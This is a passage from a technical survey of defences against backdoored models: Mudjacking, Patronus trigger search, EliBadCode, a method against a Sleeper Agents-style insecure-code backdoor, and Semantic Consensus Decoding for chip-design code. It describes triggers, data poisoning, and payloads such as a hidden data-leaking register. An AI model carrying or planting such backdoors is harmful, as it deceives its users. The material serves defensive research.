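Mudjacking, Liu and colleagues' repair method, starts after someone notices a mistake in a finished system. Suppose a classifier mislabels a stop sign with a sticker on it. The repair requires that picture, *x*_b, and another picture of a stop sign that the classifier labels correctly, *x*_r. Both show the same kind of object, but the encoder gives them very different vectors, probably because of the trigger.

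To find the trigger, Mudjacking covers one part of *x*_b at a time and measures how this changes the difference between the two vectors. The parts that matter most become the estimated trigger, *t*. If *h′* is the backdoored encoder, training then produces a repaired encoder *h″* with three properties:

- *h″*(*x*_b) ≈ *h″*(*x*_r), which corrects the original mistake;
- *h″*(*x*) ≈ *h′*(*x*) for ordinary pictures, which preserves clean performance;
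- *h″*(*x* with *t*) ≈ *h″*(*x*), which stops the trigger from affecting other pictures.

The table gives results before and after the repair. In the first three rows, the attacker had used BadEncoder to alter the weights. In the last, the attacker had poisoned image-text data with Carlini and Terzis's method.

| Encoder | User's task | Clean performance | Attack success rate | Accuracy with trigger |
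|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small image encoder | Animals and vehicles | 76.46% → 76.59% | 99.82% → 2.39% | 0.10% → 73.38% |
| CLIP | Animals and vehicles | 96.70% → 95.65% | 99.92% → 0.42% | 0.04% → 95.06% |
| CLIP | House numbers | 69.93% → 73.35% | 100% → 3.48% | 0% → 69.13% |
| Smaller image-text model | 100 kinds of object | 51.47% → 49.26% | 98.22% → 5.03% | 1.09% → 41.53% |

The last column matters because a system can have a low attack success rate and still misclassify triggered pictures. Liu and colleagues also fine-tuned only the classifier, using the misclassified picture and the user's own training data, and left the small encoder unchanged. The attack success rate fell to 0.44%, but the classifier still got only 11.14% of triggered pictures right. It had learned to avoid the attacker's label but not to recognize what the pictures showed, as one would expect if the encoder still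 gave all triggered pictures nearly the same vector.

Mudjacking requires access to the encoder's weights and a set of clean, unlabelled pictures. For CLIP, 50,000 pictures were enough, which is 0.0125% of the number in its training data. The user may also have to retrain the classifier, because the repair changes the encoder's vectors. The repair also corrects reported mistakes that are unrelated to a backdoor, with little effect on other pictures.

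The standard method works poorly if the attacker can put the trigger anywhere in a picture. In one test, it reduced the success rate of such an attack from 100% to only 41.43%. A variant that trains the model with the estimated trigger in random positions reduced it to 3.50%. Neither method helps until someone notices a triggered mistake, which may already have done harm.

### Searching for trigger words

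A program searching for a backdoor trigger can adjust a pixel slightly, but it has to replace a whole word. *Patronus* uses gradients to estimate which replacement would bring the search closest to a trigger, makes the change and repeats. It looks for several triggers at once. Each should move texts far from their normal vectors and into a tight cluster of their own. The average similarity between texts with and without a trigger was 0.08 in a backdoored BERT model and 0.97 in a clean one.

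The tests in *Patronus* covered 15 language models and the two attacks with fixed output vectors introduced by Zhang, Shen and their colleagues. The search found at least one trigger in 435 of 436 backdoored models. This figure excludes clean models, so it doesn't measure how often the search would raise a false alarm.

Finding every trigger was harder. In a separate test, the most thorough search found about 99% to 100% of single-token triggers, but only 77% to 86% of triggers that were words of several tokens.

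A user can then block inputs containing the triggers or retrain the model to ignore them. One way is to train it on the user's own labelled texts, with the triggers added and the correct labels kept. The table shows the results for BERT with one version of Shen's attack.

| User's task | Clean model's base rate | Attack success before | Attack success after | Clean performance before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
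| Film reviews | 8.02% | 100% | 7.67% | 92.09% → 92.09% |
| Offensive language | 30.90% | 100% | 29.86% | 85.81% → 86.16% |

Retraining removed practically all of the backdoor's effect in both tasks. The 29.86% success rate after retraining is close to the clean model's rate.

These results are for language models. Li and colleagues' classification triggers for code also produce fixed vectors, so a similar search might find them. But *Patronus* searches for single tokens or for words from a list of 7,000, each up to six tokens long, and a dead-code statement can be much longer.

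### Trigger searches for code models

EliBadCode, the method in *Eliminating Backdoors in Neural Code Models for Secure Code Understanding* (2024), adapts trigger search to code. It was designed for models that have finished training, and needs only 30 clean programs per class for defect or clone detection. As *Securing Code Understanding* (2026) explains, it first narrows the search to tokens that fit the programming language's naming rules. It then works out where to insert a possible trigger in each program, which helps distinguish a backdoor from other changes that mislead the model. Finally, it trains the model to stop responding to the trigger it found. Because it searches only for names, it is better suited to triggers that rename variables or functions than to triggers based on coding style.

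*Securing Code Understanding* uses the same search to study "natural backdoors" in models such as CodeBERT, CodeT5 and StarCoder. These are trigger-like weaknesses that nobody planted, so finding a working trigger does not prove that someone attacked the model. The weakness may still be worth repairing, since an attacker who discovers it could exploit it much like a planted backdoor.

KillBadCode, from *Show Me Your Code! Kill Code Poisoning* (2025), looks for signs of poisoning in training data by examining how natural the code is. It is useful to a developer checking that data, but not to someone who has only the finished weights.

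### Removing a backdoor without finding its trigger

In *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment*, Easley and Farquhar (2025) tried to remove an insecure-code backdoor without finding its trigger. The defender has to guess what the payload might be, then plants a second backdoor with a similar payload and a known trigger. The defender then trains the model to treat requests with the known trigger like ordinary requests. This training changes the model's internal representation of the request without directly training how it writes the answer.

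The stronger version of the method also trains two parts of the network against each other. One part learns new ways to bring back the insecure code, and the other learns to block them. The aim is to block so many that the attacker's unknown trigger stops working too.

Easley and Farquhar tested this on Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, using a backdoor modelled on the one in *Sleeper Agents*, with a year in the prompt as the trigger. The rate of insecure code fell by 73.0% on Gemma and 63.2% on Llama, apparently in percentage points. Gemma's rate fell to that of a model without the backdoor. Scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell by 0.9% and 0.6% respectively. The simpler version, without the contest, reduced Gemma's insecure code by only 4.9%.

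The test was demanding in that it used JavaScript, which the defender's training had left out. But both models were general-purpose language models, and the defender knew what kind of payload to expect. Training against insecure code might also have no effect on a backdoor that makes a model mislabel programs.

Easley and Farquhar also found that automatic checks can make a repair look better than it is. An older method seemed to stop a backdoor that made a model write a fixed hostile sentence, but when they read the answers themselves, they saw that the model sometimes expressed the same hostility in other words. A test that counts only exact copies of that sentence would have missed those answers.

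### Suppressing a trigger while the model writes

*Semantic Consensus Decoding* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) changes how the model chooses each token and leaves its weights unchanged. The defence is for models that write Verilog, a language for designing computer chips. Nobody can patch a flawed circuit once the chip is made. The payload they tested was a small addition that copies a circuit's input into a hidden register, from which an attacker might later recover it. The circuit otherwise works normally and passes every test.

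The defence assumes that attackers hide triggers in words that don't affect what the circuit should do. A small language model shortens each request to its functional requirements. For example, it would reduce a request for "an efficient 4-bit shift register with async reset" to the same request without "efficient". The code model then scores every possible next token twice, once using the full request and once using the short one. If *f* and *k* are these two sets of scores, and *D* is the typical difference between them, the defence uses

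*k* + e^(−β*D*) (*f* − *k*).

When the two sets are nearly the same, *D* is close to zero and the model follows the full request. A large difference may mean that a trigger is active. If β is 1.5, its usual value, and *D* is 2, only about 5% of the difference remains, so the model mostly follows the short request.

The researchers planted backdoors in three models by poisoning 5% of their fine-tuning data. The table gives averages for three kinds of trigger on 156 design tasks. The last two columns show how often the generated circuit passed its tests.

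| Model | Attack success before | Attack success with defence | Clean model passes tests | Defended model passes tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-7B | 88.89% | 3.07% | 35.26% | 44.16% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-7B | 86.54% | 0% | 42.31% | 42.52% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 92.09% | 3.42% | 41.67% | 44.66% |

The attack success rate on these tasks averaged 2.16% with the defence, compared with 23.93% when GPT-5 was asked to rephrase the requests instead. On a second set of tasks, the paper gives the average with the defence as 1.39% in one place and 2.57% in another.

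The defence may not improve the code as much as the table suggests. The defended models received requests with a trigger, so their scores don't measure how much the defence worsens the code on ordinary requests. CodeLlama's gain is especially doubtful because one of the scores behind its average, 43.18%, is not a whole number of tasks out of 156. The scores being compared may therefore come from different sets of tasks.

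An attacker could also hide the trigger in a functional requirement, which the short request would keep. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this and tried an extreme alternative that uses the names of the circuit's inputs and outputs instead of the short request. At the usual setting, it stopped every attack on Qwen2.5-Coder, but the share of circuits that passed their tests fell from 45.94% to 17.10%.

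The paper also derives a mathematical limit on how far a trigger can push the model towards the payload. The proof assumes that *D* is about as large as the push itself, but *D* is an average over the whole vocabulary. If a trigger raised the score of one token out of 32,000 by 10 and left the others unchanged, *D* would be only about 0.06, and about 92% of the push would remain. The experimental results are therefore better evidence for the defence than the proof.

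### What users can check in the output

Users can check generated code without knowing the trigger, because inspection tools examine each program as the model produces it. A compiler rejects code that breaks the language's rules, but it would accept the altered voting-age check in the earlier example, which only a well-chosen test would catch. A security scanner looks for known dangerous patterns, such as the weak encryption mode that Schuster's attack made models suggest. Yang's hidden register would pass functional tests, so a tool or person would have to look for parts of the circuit that serve no purpose.

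These tools have nothing to inspect when a classifier outputs only a label. If a poisoned defect detector labels a program "safe", the user can only examine the program again or, as Li and colleagues suggested, compare the result with those of models from other checkpoints. Agreement between two fine-tuned copies of the same checkpoint would be weak evidence, because both could have inherited the backdoor.

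Pictures are harder to check than code because there is usually no single correct result. A person might notice an unrequested logo but would not see the mark that leaks information about a conversation. The forensic classifiers that Braun's group tried were unreliable. Comparing a suspect image generator with a clean one could reveal a visible payload, but only if the tester happened to include the trigger in a prompt.

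DECREE, Mudjacking and *Patronus* were tested on models that turn inputs into vectors, and Semantic Consensus Decoding on models that write code. These results don't show whether the methods would work on a unified model that generates pictures. Training on pairs in both directions is also of little help to someone who has only the finished checkpoint.
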